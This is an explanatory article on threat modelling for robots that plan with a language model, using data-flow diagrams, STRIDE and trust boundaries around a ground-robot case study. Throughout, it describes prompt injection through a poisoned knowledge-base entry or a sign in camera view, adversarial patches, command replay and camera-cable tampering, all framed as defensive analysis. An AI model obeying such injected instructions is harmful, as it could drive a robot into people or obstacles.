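# Threat modelling for robots and other cyber-physical systems that use AI: data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

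## What is a threat model, and what changes when the system can move things?

A threat model is a structured description of a system, what an attacker could make go wrong with it, and what its makers do about that. Engineers try to build one early, while the design is still on paper and easy to change. The practice developed around ordinary software and has since spread to cyber-physical systems, such as power grids, insulin pumps, cars and warehouse robots, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Some robots now get their plans from a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, and this introduces a class of weakness that older machines did not have.

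*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a Microsoft paper that much of the field builds on, distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is anything that might happen to a system and have a bad effect. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. With a phone-controlled door lock, for example, the threat is that a stranger could open the door, the vulnerability is an unprotected radio signal between phone and lock, and the attack is replaying a copy of that signal. The paper's definition of a threat also includes accidents, which threat modellers mostly leave to safety engineers.

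### The four questions

Much threat modelling today follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives his reasons for being particular about their wording, which explain much about the practice.

The first question is "What are we working on?" A team answers it with a description of the system, usually a diagram. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that reviews everything it is building reopens decisions about finished parts, where changes are expensive. The second question, "What can go wrong?", leaves out the word "threat" so that a manager or an engineer from another field can answer without arguing over what counts as one. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", is broader than asking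 for fixes, because a team can reduce a risk, drop the feature that causes it, pass the risk to someone else or accept it.

The last question is "Did we do a good job?" It began as a mechanical check of whether a diagram existed and anyone had found threats, and grew to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a 2020 statement by a group of practitioners, changes "good" to "good enough". Shostack sees the appeal of that for beginners, but he thinks it distracts from the long term, because "enough" is hard to assess.

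Teams usually describe a system with a data-flow diagram and search it for threats with a checklist called STRIDE.

### A door lock as a data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram (DFD) has four kinds of element, and a front door lock that the householder opens from a phone involves all of them. The householder is an external entity, meaning a person or piece of code outside the designers' control. The phone app is a process, which is running code, and so is the firmware inside the lock. The list of permitted phones in the lock's memory is a data store. The unlock request from the app to the firmware is a data flow, and so is the reply that the door is open. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) traces the notation to software engineering and system analysis. Security engineers later adopted it and added a fifth symbol,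 the trust boundary.

A trust boundary is a line in the diagram where either the level of trust in data or the party in control changes. In the example, it runs around the lock. The firmware and the list are inside it, and the manufacturer controls both. The app is outside because it runs on a phone full of other people's software, even though the manufacturer may have written it. The unlock request crosses the boundary, so the firmware must verify who sent it before the bolt moves.

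Where to draw these lines is partly a matter of judgement. The research organisation MITRE and the industry consortium MDIC wrote the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) with funding from the US Food and Drug Administration. The playbook describes a trust boundary as a record of the team's assumptions rather than a part of the machine. It advises looking for places where a control already exists, such as a login or a firewall, and drawing closed shapes instead of arcs, which leave it unclear what is inside. A boundary that no data flow crosses also deserves attention, because the diagram may be missing the route an attacker would take. The door lock's casing is one such boundary, since legitimate users never open it but a burglar with a screwdriver might.

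### STRIDE

The team then uses the diagram to look for threats. STRIDE lists six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have. The pairs below follow *stride chart* (Shostack, 2007), a teaching aid from Shostack's time at Microsoft, and the examples apply them to the door lock.

| Threat | Property it violates | On the door lock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger's phone passes for the householder's |
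| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the list of permitted phones |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A lodger denies having opened the door, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper works out from status messages when the house is empty |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of connection requests keeps the householder out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A guest with a one-day pass adds permanent users |

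Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published the list on 1 April 1999 in *Interface*, an internal Microsoft journal. The company's Security Task Force wanted every product team to apply it during design. The method spread outside Microsoft, but outsiders could not read the paper for more than a decade. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* calls the paper revolutionary because it was the first to give structure to the search for threats. Shostack's own paper on smart cards, written at about the same time with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, presented what two experts had found by thinking hard, whereas a checklist lets non-experts search too. By 2007 Microsoft had stopped asking its developers to brainstorm from a blank page, having found that brainstorming went much better with some structure.

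The STRIDE categories overlap. If a patient exploits a flaw in a hospital's web portal and sees everybody's records, that is both elevation of privilege and information disclosure. MITRE and MDIC advise teams to pick a category that is good enough and move on, because the point is to write the threat down. Checking every element against all six categories takes a long time, so analysts use STRIDE-per-element and STRIDE-per-interaction, which narrow the search to likely combinations.

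A deeper weakness appears in systems built from parts. *Threat Modeling*, an early Microsoft article on the method, concedes that a team can address every threat to every component without proving that the whole system is secure. Threats often appear only when two systems are connected, because the connection breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. A robot that combines a cloud service, several cameras and motors has many such connections.

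People applied STRIDE to physical equipment well before they applied it to language models. Khan, McLaughlin and colleagues presented *STRIDE-based threat modeling for cyber-physical systems* at a conference on smart grids in 2017, and *Evidence-Based Threat Modeling for ICS* (2024) lists further uses on smart meters and on equipment that synchronises a cut-off section of a grid with the rest. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khalil, Bahsi and colleagues, 2023) sets out a full procedure for a microgrid, a small local power network, from identifying assets and drawing the diagram to ranking the threats. The medical-device playbook works through a fictional ankle monitor that predicts strokes, and lists threats that include false readings and an attacker draining the battery.

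### A robot that plans with a language model

Hayretdin Bahsi, one of the microgrid researchers, later helped apply the same approach to a robot. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models a ground vehicle that works with a nearby computer, called the edge server, and with an LLM that an outside company runs in the cloud. Such machines have three main parts.

The LLM planner turns an instruction and a description of the scene into steps for the robot. If an operator asks for a pallet to go to bay four, for example, the planner might return a sequence of movements and checks. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, lists translating instructions into steps, along with splitting and ordering tasks, among the main strengths of language models in robots. The scene description comes from the perception pipeline, which consists of the sensors and models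 that capture and interpret images, lidar (distance measurements by laser) and other signals. The robot controller converts each of the planner's steps into commands for wheels, joints or grippers.

Commercial systems divide the work similarly. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a Google model from July 2026 that plans multi-step tasks, can use Google Search, and leaves motor control to a second model. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, the successor platform, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs on cloud servers, and humanoid robots using it have assembled car components in Mercedes-Benz factories.

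That second model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and instructions directly into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that developers start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it further until it outputs actions alongside or instead of text. A VLA can operate under a planner, as in Google's system, or replace the planner.

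The choice matters to a threat modeller because a written plan is a data flow that an analyst can mark on the diagram and an engineer can log or test against speed limits before anything moves. A VLA on its own produces no such plan to inspect. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can edit or audit what a VLA has learned once training ends. That survey contrasts VLAs with robots that write their own code, so it may overstate the difference. Some VLAs are also divided into a slow model that interprets the scene and a fast one that produces movement, though the data passed between them may not be readable by a person.

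Prompt injection, one of two kinds of attack specific to these models, is text or images that a model treats as instructions although their source has no authority to instruct it. It works because an LLM receives the designers' rules, the operator's request and any supporting data as one stream, with no reliable marker of which words carry authority. The user may submit the hostile text directly, or it may arrive indirectly through data such as a web page or a sign in front of a camera. Nagaraja and colleagues describe an entry in an outside knowledge base which claims that a site has suspended its obstacle-avoidance rules in one area. A planner that consults the entry may produce a plan that ignores obstacles, even though the operator has typed nothing unusual.

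An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. For example, a patch on a wall or jacket, printed with a pattern computed by an attacker, can cause a vision model to miss a person or a barrier. A prompt injection on a printed sign exploits a different failure, since it can work even if the camera and the vision model read every letter correctly.

### What physical action changes

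Information security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nagaraja and colleagues add safety and put safe physical behaviour first among their objectives. An injected instruction that would make a chatbot give its user misleading text can contribute to a collision when it reaches a robot.

STRIDE has no category for safety, so physical harm enters the analysis as a consequence of its six threats and changes how much each one matters. Denial of service is the clearest case. In 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg were thinking of machines that crash and need a restart, and they thought it reasonable in many cases to identify such a threat and leave it unaddressed. On the ground robot, an attacker who jams the wireless link cuts off remote guidance, and without a fail-safe the vehicle may go on executing its last command indefinitely. Tampering can also have physical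 consequences. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) lists five classes of attack on factory robots and their physical effects. For example, altering the calibration can damage the robot, and changing the robot's state, or only the state shown on the operator's screen, can get the operator hurt.

Physical harm may also be irreversible. An administrator can restore a corrupted database from a backup, but a crushed hand may never fully recover. Nagaraja and colleagues note that any control command they send over the wireless link could have irreversible physical consequences. Finding the bad command in a log an hour later helps the investigation but doesn't undo the injury. Defences therefore have to act before the command reaches the motors, a stricter requirement than most office software has to meet.

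In the robot's diagram, the physical environment is an external entity, like a user or a cloud service, because it receives the robot's actions and supplies its sensor input. Anyone nearby can alter that input with a poster, a patch or a projector, without a password. Kohnfelder and Garg listed physical security among the problems that software could not fully address, and observed that most software was built on the assumption that it was already in place. That assumption is unsafe for a robot that drives through a loading bay or a hospital corridor.

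Ordinary data-flow diagrams make this input easy to overlook. Liebl and colleagues point out that a sensor could count as a process, a data store or an external entity, and that a designer who cannot decide may leave it out. They had computing students model a wearable companion robot that listens for spoken commands. Of the students given only the standard elements, 58% left out the microphone and none drew the battery. Of those also given a symbol for physical components, 93% used it for the microphone. Some of that gap probably comes from the drawing software, which listed a ready-made microphone for the second group.

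## How do you draw a data-flow diagram of a robot that plans with a language model?

An analyst can start with a coarse diagram of the system and then break any process into smaller ones. Nagaraja and colleagues do this in two steps for their ground robot.

The first diagram, Level 0, shows the outside parties and the system's main components. An operator gives the robot tasks. The edge server collects observations, tracks the task and runs the planning. It requests a plan from an LLM in the cloud and sends the resulting commands to the robot over a wireless link. A camera on the site and an outside information service supply further input. This is enough for a team to agree on what the system includes. But the edge server is a single box, so the diagram doesn't show which piece of software first handles the operator's words or a camera frame.

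Level 1 divides the edge server into five processes and three data stores, and keeps the robot whole as a sixth process.

| Label | Element | What it is or does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | User | Gives tasks in ordinary language and reads status reports |
| E2 | Physical environment | Everything around the robot that it senses or acts on |
| E3 | External camera | Sees more of the workspace than the robot's own sensors |
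| E4 | External resource service | Supplies outside information, such as maps or weather |
| E5 | Cloud LLM | Interprets the task and returns a plan |
| P1 | User Interface | Accepts tasks from logged-in operators and returns status |
| P2 | Orchestrator | Turns the plan into commands that the robot can execute |
| P3 | LLM Interaction Manager | Sends prompts to E5 and handles the replies |
| P4 | Prompt Builder | Assembles the text that E5 will receive |
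| P5 | Sensor Ingestion and Vision Encoder | Turns sensor data and video into a scene description |
| P6 | Autonomous Platform | The robot itself |
| D1 | State/Session Memory | Holds the task's context and intermediate results |
| D2 | Skill/Tool Library | Lists the robot's skills and the limits on using them |
| D3 | Prompt and Policy Assets | Holds standing instructions, worked examples and safety rules |

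The data flows in the diagram are numbered DF1 to DF26. Fourteen matter most to the analysis because they connect the edge server (inside trust boundary TB1), the robot (inside TB2) and the outside world.

| Flow | Route | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DF1, DF2 | E1 to P1, and back | Task in, status out |
| DF3, DF4 | Between P2 and E4 | The edge server's own queries to outside services |
| DF5, DF6 | P3 to E5, and back | Prompt out, plan and tool requests in |
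| DF7 | P2 to P6 | Control commands |
| DF8 | P6 to P2 | Reports on whether an action succeeded |
| DF9 | P6 to P5 | Sensor data |
| DF10 | P6 to E2 | Physical action |
| DF11 | E2 to P6 | What the robot's sensors pick up |
| DF13 | E3 to P5 | Video |
| DF14, DF15 | Between E5 and E4 | The LLM's own queries to outside services |

### One instruction, from the user to the wheels and back

Suppose the operator asks the robot to move a pallet to bay four. The request enters on DF1, and P1 checks its form. P2 forwards it to P4, which builds a prompt from the request, the session so far (D1), the standing rules (D3) and P5's description of the scene. P3 then sends the prompt to E5 on DF5.

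E5 may query E4 over DF14 and DF15 while it works on the plan. The edge server cannot observe that exchange. The finished plan returns to P3 over DF6 and goes on to P2, which looks up the matching skill for each step in D2. P2 then sends the commands to the robot over DF7, and the wheels turn (DF10).

The robot's sensors register the result over DF11. P6 reports to P2 over DF8 whether the action succeeded, and sends its sensor data to P5 over DF9. P5 combines that data with the video from E3 into a new scene description for the next prompt. The operator gets a status report over DF2.

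The LLM never commands the motors directly, because everything it proposes has to pass through P3 and P2. The operator's words, the safety rules and a description of whatever the cameras saw all reach E5 in the same package.

### Why the model, the surroundings and the robot get the symbols they do

The choice of symbol affects which threats an analyst looks for. Nagaraja and colleagues use a standard mapping from Shostack's 2014 textbook, in which a process can suffer all six STRIDE threats. A data flow can suffer tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and a data store can suffer those three plus repudiation. An external entity can suffer only spoofing and repudiation.

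Nagaraja and colleagues draw the cloud LLM as an external entity rather than a process, even though it does most of the reasoning, because its provider controls the weights, the training data and the computers it runs on. The robot's makers can't inspect or fix any of these. They can only decide what to send to the LLM and what to do with the reply. The analysis therefore treats the LLM as untrusted and looks for threats in the flows to and from it (DF5 and DF6) and in P3, which handles them. It leaves out attacks on the model's training, which is reasonable for a customer of the service. However, a poisoned model would still produce bad plans, and the diagram covers this only by assuming that any plan may be bad.

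A company that ran its own copy of the model, or moved the model onto the robot, would instead draw it as a process inside a trust boundary, and the analyst would have to consider all six threats.

The physical environment is also an entity, E2. Including it gives DF10 and DF11 an endpoint and extends the STRIDE analysis to the robot's surroundings. Spoofing E2 means falsifying the scene, for example with a misleading sign or an adversarial patch. Repudiation fits less naturally because an environment can't deny anything, but Nagaraja and colleagues apply it to the problem that, without signed and timestamped sensor records, investigators can't establish after an accident whether the scene was genuine.

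Drawing the robot as one process keeps the diagram manageable and focused on planning. The diagram loosely indicates the sensor modules, the onboard computer and the controller within P6, but the analysts did not treat them as separate elements when they searched for threats. One attack in the analysis uses hardware inserted in the cable between a camera and the onboard computer, where it can alter images before any software receives them. The analysts knew about this attack from an earlier demonstration and added it under the robot's contact with its surroundings. The cable is not a data flow in the Level 1 diagram, so someone who relied on the diagram alone would probably have missed the attack.

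### The same route as a loop

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, describe this circuit in a form that fits many machines. Their survey covers 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and it describes one round of a robot's activity as a chain of steps. The first steps lead from what the robot receives to a plan:

$$(u, m_t, o_t) \rightarrow s_t \rightarrow h_t \rightarrow p_t$$

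The remaining steps lead from the plan to a new physical state:

$$p_t \rightarrow a_t \rightarrow r_{t+1} \rightarrow x_{t+1}$$

The subscript *t* counts the rounds. The task *u* has no subscript because it can stay the same from one round to the next. The system combines the task with memory and retrieved information (*m*) and raw observations (*o*) to produce a structured description of the world (*s*). From this description, the model forms internal reasoning (*h*), then a plan (*p*), then an executable action (*a*). The action changes the state of the robot (*r*) and of its surroundings (*x*). The sensors then take a new observation, and the next round begins.

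Most of these quantities appear in the ground robot's diagram. The last column of the table shows what happens to them if a VLA replaces the planner.

| Quantity | On the ground robot | With a VLA instead of the planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task, *u* | DF1 | Visible |
| Memory and retrieved information, *m* | D1, and replies from E4 | Visible if the system has any |
| Observation, *o* | DF9 and DF13 | Visible |
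| World state, *s* | Scene description from P5 | May be hidden inside the model |
| Reasoning, *h* | Hidden inside E5 | Hidden inside the model |
| Plan, *p* | DF6 | May be hidden inside the model |
| Action, *a* | DF7 | Visible |
| Robot state, *r* | Inside P6, with reports on DF8 | Visible in the same reports |
| Surroundings, *x* | E2 | Visible |

The VLA therefore removes the middle of the diagram. P5 no longer has to write a scene description, no plan arrives on DF6, and P2 has no steps to look up in D2. A hostile sign in front of the camera may still affect the robot, but the analyst can attach that threat only to the images that enter the model and the actions that leave it. Liu and colleagues warn that this leaves nearly all safety enforcement to limits on the controls, such as a maximum speed, and makes the cause of a failure hard to find. They want developers to give VLAs extra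 outputs that a monitor can check, including the model's uncertainty and an estimate of how dangerous an action is, and each of these would add a data flow to the diagram.

Other designs add to the middle. Some robots have a world model, which forecasts the results of actions before the robot commits to them. Liu and colleagues write this as

$$\hat{x}_{t+1:t+H} = W(s_t, a_{t:t+H-1})$$

where the world model *W* takes the current state and the next *H* actions and predicts the surroundings over the next *H* steps. On a diagram, *W* would be one more process, and its forecast would be one more flow for an attacker to corrupt.

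### Does the notation need new symbols?

The ground robot's diagram uses only standard symbols. This fits Shostack's (2026) claim in *PHANTOM-B* that data-flow diagrams "don't even require extension" for LLMs or for MCP servers, which connect a model to outside tools. His example is a product that runs a Llama model with weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He draws an ordinary diagram, marks off the part that contains the LLM, and applies an extra list of eight threats there. *ASTRIDE* (2025) also accepts ordinary data-flow diagrams as input and extends the list of threats, adding a category for attacks on AI agents to STRIDE.

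The criticism that data-flow diagrams show too little predates LLM robots. In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) credit the diagrams with being simple, adaptable to any level of detail and independent of any particular technology, but find four gaps. The diagrams lack precise security concepts, and the trust boundary in particular has several competing meanings. The diagrams also don't show where software physically runs, or which protections depend on a lower layer, such as an encrypted connection. They describe data only by a label on an arrow.

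That last gap matters most for a robot with an LLM. Sion and colleagues point out that a label doesn't show whether the receiver treats the data as data or as code. Their example is SQL injection, in which text from a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Shostack explains that prompt injection got its name from this attack. On the ground robot, DF13 carries video, and the arrow looks the same whether P5 uses the video only to locate a pallet or also copies the words on a sign into the prompt. The diagram gives an analyst no reason to ask which it is unless they already know about prompt injection.

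Shostack has replied to Sion and colleagues, though not on this point. In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he recommends their paper but objects to its question of whether the diagrams are "enough", which implies that one standard could suit every organisation. The blog also invites anyone who wants a different kind of data-flow diagram to define one and give it its own name. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024) notes that there is no official standard, and many published styles already add items to the basic four.

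The disagreement is about the drawbacks of enriching the diagrams. Faily, Scandariato, Shostack and colleagues (2020) accept, in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, that the diagrams' limited meaning makes them hard to reason about. But they warn that adding to them could make them less simple, and people less willing to use them.

*RAD-AI* (2026) shows how a diagram could include more detail. It extends C4, another notation for software, with labels for machine-learning models, data pipelines, monitors and points where a human steps in. A separate diagram shows the boundaries around components whose output can vary, with a note on each boundary stating how confident the output must be, what the system does when confidence is too low, and how performance degrades. A note around E5 would tell a threat modeller what the ground robot does when no usable plan arrives.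 However, the notation is mainly meant for documentation, and someone has to fill in the notes.

One small comparison suggests that the threat list matters more than the diagram's symbols, at least for the LLM parts. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. It compared the results with the security organisation OWASP's list of ten LLM risks, nine of which could apply. The first method used a plain diagram and a threat list based on STRIDE, and it covered three of the nine but missed prompt injection. The second also used a fairly plain diagram, but its list included prompt injection, and it covered four. The third had special symbols for prompts and pre-trained models and covered the same four, though it tied one of them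 to more parts of the system.

Seven members of the company's development team rated the third method highest on every question. But it was the only one with supporting software, and the seven had read a report on the results without trying the methods. The study covered one system and had few participants, so it can't establish much. It does show that an analyst can find prompt injection on a plain diagram if the checklist mentions it.

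### The Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram

The case for new symbols is stronger for hardware than for an LLM. An LLM is code that runs, so it fits the definition of a process, or of an external entity if someone else runs it. Liebl and colleagues point out that a microphone or a motor has no such obvious place in the diagram. Their Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram adds two elements. A Physical Link is a part that connects the device to the physical world, such as a microphone, a motor or a battery. An Interface is a means of communication, such as Wi-Fi, a USB socket or JTAG, a port that engineers use for debugging.

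They also propose a second drawing, the hardware diagram, which reuses the same symbols for physical things. A data store can stand for a memory chip, a process for a microprocessor, and a trust boundary for a circuit board or the casing. Instead of drawing data flows on it, the designer links the two drawings by noting which chip holds a file or which interface carries a flow.

On the ground robot, this would break P6 into its parts. The cameras, the lidar and the wheel motors would be Physical Links. The wireless adapter would be an Interface, with a note that it carries DF7, DF8 and DF9. The designer could also enter the connection between the camera and the onboard computer as an Interface. An analyst going through the parts would then have a reason to ask who can tamper with that connection.

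### What the experiment found

Liebl and colleagues tested the two new elements with fourth-year computing students. The students had to imagine that they wanted to sell a smart device they had built, but were worried about its security and privacy. The device was Jaimico, an open-source companion robot that sits on the wearer's shoulders. It answers spoken commands, measures body temperature, reads heart activity from a wearable and, in the study's partly fictional description, detects Covid-19 from recorded coughs.

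Five of the 46 volunteers took part in a trial run. The paper reports on 26 of the rest, in two groups, and leaves out a third group that used different software. Everyone read an introduction to the threat lists and the notation, watched a video and then had up to three hours to model the device and list attacks. Both groups could make a hardware diagram, and one group also had the Physical Link and the Interface.

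The researchers discarded duplicates, attacks outside the task, attacks that were unlikely to be correct, and generic entries that anyone could copy from a checklist. They called the rest relevant attack scenarios.

| Average per student, or share of students | With the new elements | Plain notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant attack scenarios | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Highly specific or hard-to-find scenarios | 39.1 | 17.7 |
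| Scenarios that threaten privacy | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Scenarios from the hardware diagram | 29.1 | 9.5 |
| Time spent | 111 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Drew the debug port | 86% | 8% |
| Drew the Wi-Fi connection | 86% | 8% |

The difference in the number of relevant scenarios found was large, even though individual results varied a lot. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one with the new elements would have found more about seven times out of eight. The difference in time was not significant.

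Students with the new elements seem to have found more scenarios because they drew more parts to analyse. In the plain group, 58% left out the microphone, 25% drew it as a process and 17% drew it as an external entity. Students with the new elements found about 11 scenarios each through Physical Links and another 11 through Interfaces. They found 27.9 on the standard elements, almost exactly as many as the plain group found in total, so they were no better at analysing the parts that both groups drew.

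It is less clear whether the symbols themselves made the difference. In the drawing software, the new elements came with a list of ready-made items, including a microphone, a loudspeaker, Bluetooth and the debug port. Students who scrolled through the list were reminded of what such devices contain, and adding an item led to further scenarios. Liebl and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would have needed more groups, without the ready-made items, to separate the two effects. A plain data-flow diagram with a printed parts list might have worked as well. The number of scenarios is also only a rough measure of quality, since the researchers themselves judged which ones were probably correct. The students used a tool called TTModeler, and Liebl works for emgarde, which has a product called TTModeler Pro.

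The group sizes in the paper also appear to be swapped. The text says that 12 students had the new elements and 14 had the plain notation. But it also says that three plain-notation students, a quarter of that group, drew the microphone as a process, which means the group had 12 students. In the other group, 93% drew the microphone as a Physical Link, which matches 13 students out of 14 but no whole number out of 12. The average numbers of scenarios per student, 49.93 and 27.25, also give whole totals of 699 and 327 for groups of 14 and 12, while the sizes in the text give fractions. The findings don't change, because the averages and percentages already reflect the true sizes. The study's dataset, *Data for a threat modelling approach to enhance the security*, which belongs to Liebl's doctoral thesis, should show which sizes are correct.

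The paper's discussion of privacy threats contains a second mistake. It says the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the results section reports a highly significant difference. The results section is more believable, because the averages were 5.0 and 0.25 with little spread.

Liebl and colleagues then asked 15 practitioners to try the method, mostly on their own devices. Eight worked for manufacturers and seven for service providers, and nine of the 15 were security experts. They spent between two hours and two days on it. All 15 agreed that a hardware diagram is worth making, 13 of them strongly. Their agreement is useful support because the student experiment did not compare people with and without a hardware diagram.

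Participants were slightly less positive about the two new elements. About 75% agreed that each one added value, and 17% disagreed. Those percentages correspond to 12 answers, so three people seem to have skipped the question. In the interviews, one security expert said that debug ports are often overlooked, and another had struggled to represent hardware clearly. But several participants couldn't see the difference between a Physical Link and an Interface, and some feared that the new elements could make a model vaguer.

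Shostack and Liebl and colleagues mostly discuss different parts of the machine, so a team can take advice from both. For the ground robot, the standard symbols are enough for E5 and the edge server, as long as the threat list includes prompt injection. P6 needs at least an inventory of its sensors, motors and ports, but it matters less whether the team draws them with special symbols or lists them in text.

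### Time and feedback

Neither notation can show time. Nagaraja and colleagues describe an attacker who records a valid command on the wireless link and replays it later, when the path is no longer clear. The replayed command has the same content as the original and takes the same route (DF7), so the two look identical on the diagram even though the replay comes at the wrong time.

Liu and colleagues observe that a large model acting as a safety checker can also be too slow to examine every action of a robot that issues many commands a second. They suggest running fast geometric checks on each movement and using a slower model to audit the meaning of the robot's actions at longer intervals. A data-flow diagram would show both checkers as identical boxes, so a reader couldn't tell whether either one finishes before the robot moves.

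The diagram shows feedback a little better, since DF10 and DF11 form a visible loop between the robot and its surroundings. But the two arrows don't show whether an error will fade or grow with each pass, and a threat that looks minor on a single pass can be serious after fifty. Liu and colleagues explain how an error can grow: an altered image slightly changes a movement, which changes what the camera sees next and makes the following movement further off.

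A diagram also includes only the flows that the people who drew it know about, and a working robot may have others. Sion and colleagues note that when a diagram can't hold a piece of information, at best someone writes it down as an assumption, and at worst it stays in people's heads. For the ground robot, one such assumption would be how old a command on DF7 may be before P6 must refuse it.

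## Where do the trust boundaries go when the surroundings can carry instructions?

The ground robot's diagram has two trust boundaries, TB1 around the edge server and TB2 around the robot. Nagaraja and colleagues drew them around the parts the system protects directly, so all five external entities are outside. They consider TB2 especially critical because commands that cross it become movement.

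They then looked for threats where data crosses a boundary, and grouped 14 flows into six crossings.

| Crossing | Where it is | Flows | Boundary crossed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (i) | User and edge server (E1, P1) | DF1, DF2 | TB1 |
| (ii) | Edge server and cloud LLM (P3, E5) | DF5, DF6 | TB1 |
| (iii) | External camera to edge server (E3, P5) | DF13 | TB1 |
| (iv) | Edge server and outside service (P2, E4) | DF3, DF4 | TB1 |
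| (iv) | Cloud LLM and outside service (E5, E4) | DF14, DF15 | Neither |
| (v) | Edge server and robot (P2 and P5, P6) | DF7, DF8, DF9 | TB1 and TB2 |
| (vi) | Robot and surroundings (P6, E2) | DF10, DF11 | TB2 |

The list of crossings depends on the architecture. If the LLM ran on the robot, crossings (ii) and (v) would merge into one boundary. An attacker could no longer intercept prompts on the network, but a small onboard computer would have to do all the processing.

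Data that stays inside TB1 gets less scrutiny. Nagaraja and colleagues assume that everything there runs on one host under the same administrators, so P5 crosses no trust boundary when it passes its scene description to P4. This is a normal simplification, but P5 turns whatever enters as video on DF13 into text, and without a boundary between P5 and P4, nothing requires P4 to check that text.

### An adviser that the system needs but cannot trust

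Nagaraja and colleagues treat E5 as an "untrusted advisor". They never assume that its output is safe, correct or within the rules, even if nobody has attacked the model. For example, it might return a well-formed plan that sends the robot down a narrow aisle at full speed. A web server can turn away a suspicious visitor and carry on, but the robot needs E5's plans and would stand still if P3 rejected them all.

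*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, by the cybersecurity consultant GTKlondike, reached a similar position in the week that OWASP started work on its list of LLM risks. In ordinary software, the main concern at a trust boundary is user input. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* applies the boundary around the LLM to output as well, because anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output. It also recommends that software outside the model restrict which data and actions the LLM can request, because the model has no built-in way to check who is authorised to do what.

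Calling the LLM an adviser also implies that something else makes the decisions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries have issued guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It also recommends limiting AI's control of equipment without a person in the loop, and keeping conventional automation or manual operation as a fallback.

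The guidance places LLMs mainly in business networks, where they might analyse data exported from the plant. The ground robot uses one much closer to the machinery. Its diagram shows no person approving the plan, so only P3, P2 or the robot could reject it.

### A tool call inside the provider's cloud

When E5 looks something up through E4, neither the query (DF14) nor the reply (DF15) passes through the edge server. An analyst who examined only the flows through TB1 and TB2 would leave out both. Nagaraja and colleagues include them because E5 is working on the robot's behalf, and anything it retrieves can affect the plan that enters TB1 on DF6.

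They consider this route a bigger threat than the edge server's own queries. When P2 requests a map from E4 over DF3 and DF4, it can log or check the reply, but when E5 makes the query, P3 receives only the finished plan, with no record of the query. The route can also leak information, because E5 holds the whole prompt and an attacker who manipulates E5 may get it to send parts of that prompt elsewhere.

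DF14 and DF15 need special treatment only because both boundaries are drawn around what the robot's operators protect. Control also changes between the LLM's provider and E4, so an analyst could draw another boundary around the provider's cloud. DF14 and DF15 would then cross it and could be treated like any other flow that crosses a boundary. The operators still couldn't install a check there, but they wouldn't need a special rule to remember the threat.

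A team may be able to avoid the hidden route by disabling E5's own lookups and having P2 fetch the information instead, if the provider allows it. The edge server can then see the reply, although the reply's text still ends up in the prompt. CISA warns that vendors may not reveal which functions make outside connections, and it advises buyers to specify when they can switch AI features off.

### Why a line around the server does not separate instructions from data

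A sign in the camera's view can change the plan even if every boundary crossing is well defended. The operator may have logged in, and the video may come unaltered from the real camera, but a description of the sign still goes into the same prompt as everything else.

Telephone companies once had a similar problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the network used to carry control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to it. A new signalling system, which became standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

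Databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the text a user typed so that the database never runs that text. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs may never get such a fix. An LLM processes all its input as tokens, which are fragments of text, and predicts the next token from all those before it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking some text as data or training the model to favour instructions, but they are adding a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology doesn't have. Shostack likewise calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" and describes the best defences against LLM weaknesses as probabilistic.

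Developers train models to follow the user's text as commands and to treat text from tools as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (March 2026) helps to explain why this training falls short. It measured which role a model assigns to a passage internally, and found that models rely on insecure features such as writing style, which an attacker can imitate. A passage's position also affects the role it is assigned, and the paper offers this as the reason the developer's standing instructions lose priority as they get longer. If so, a team that keeps adding safety rules to D3 may be weakening the ones already there.

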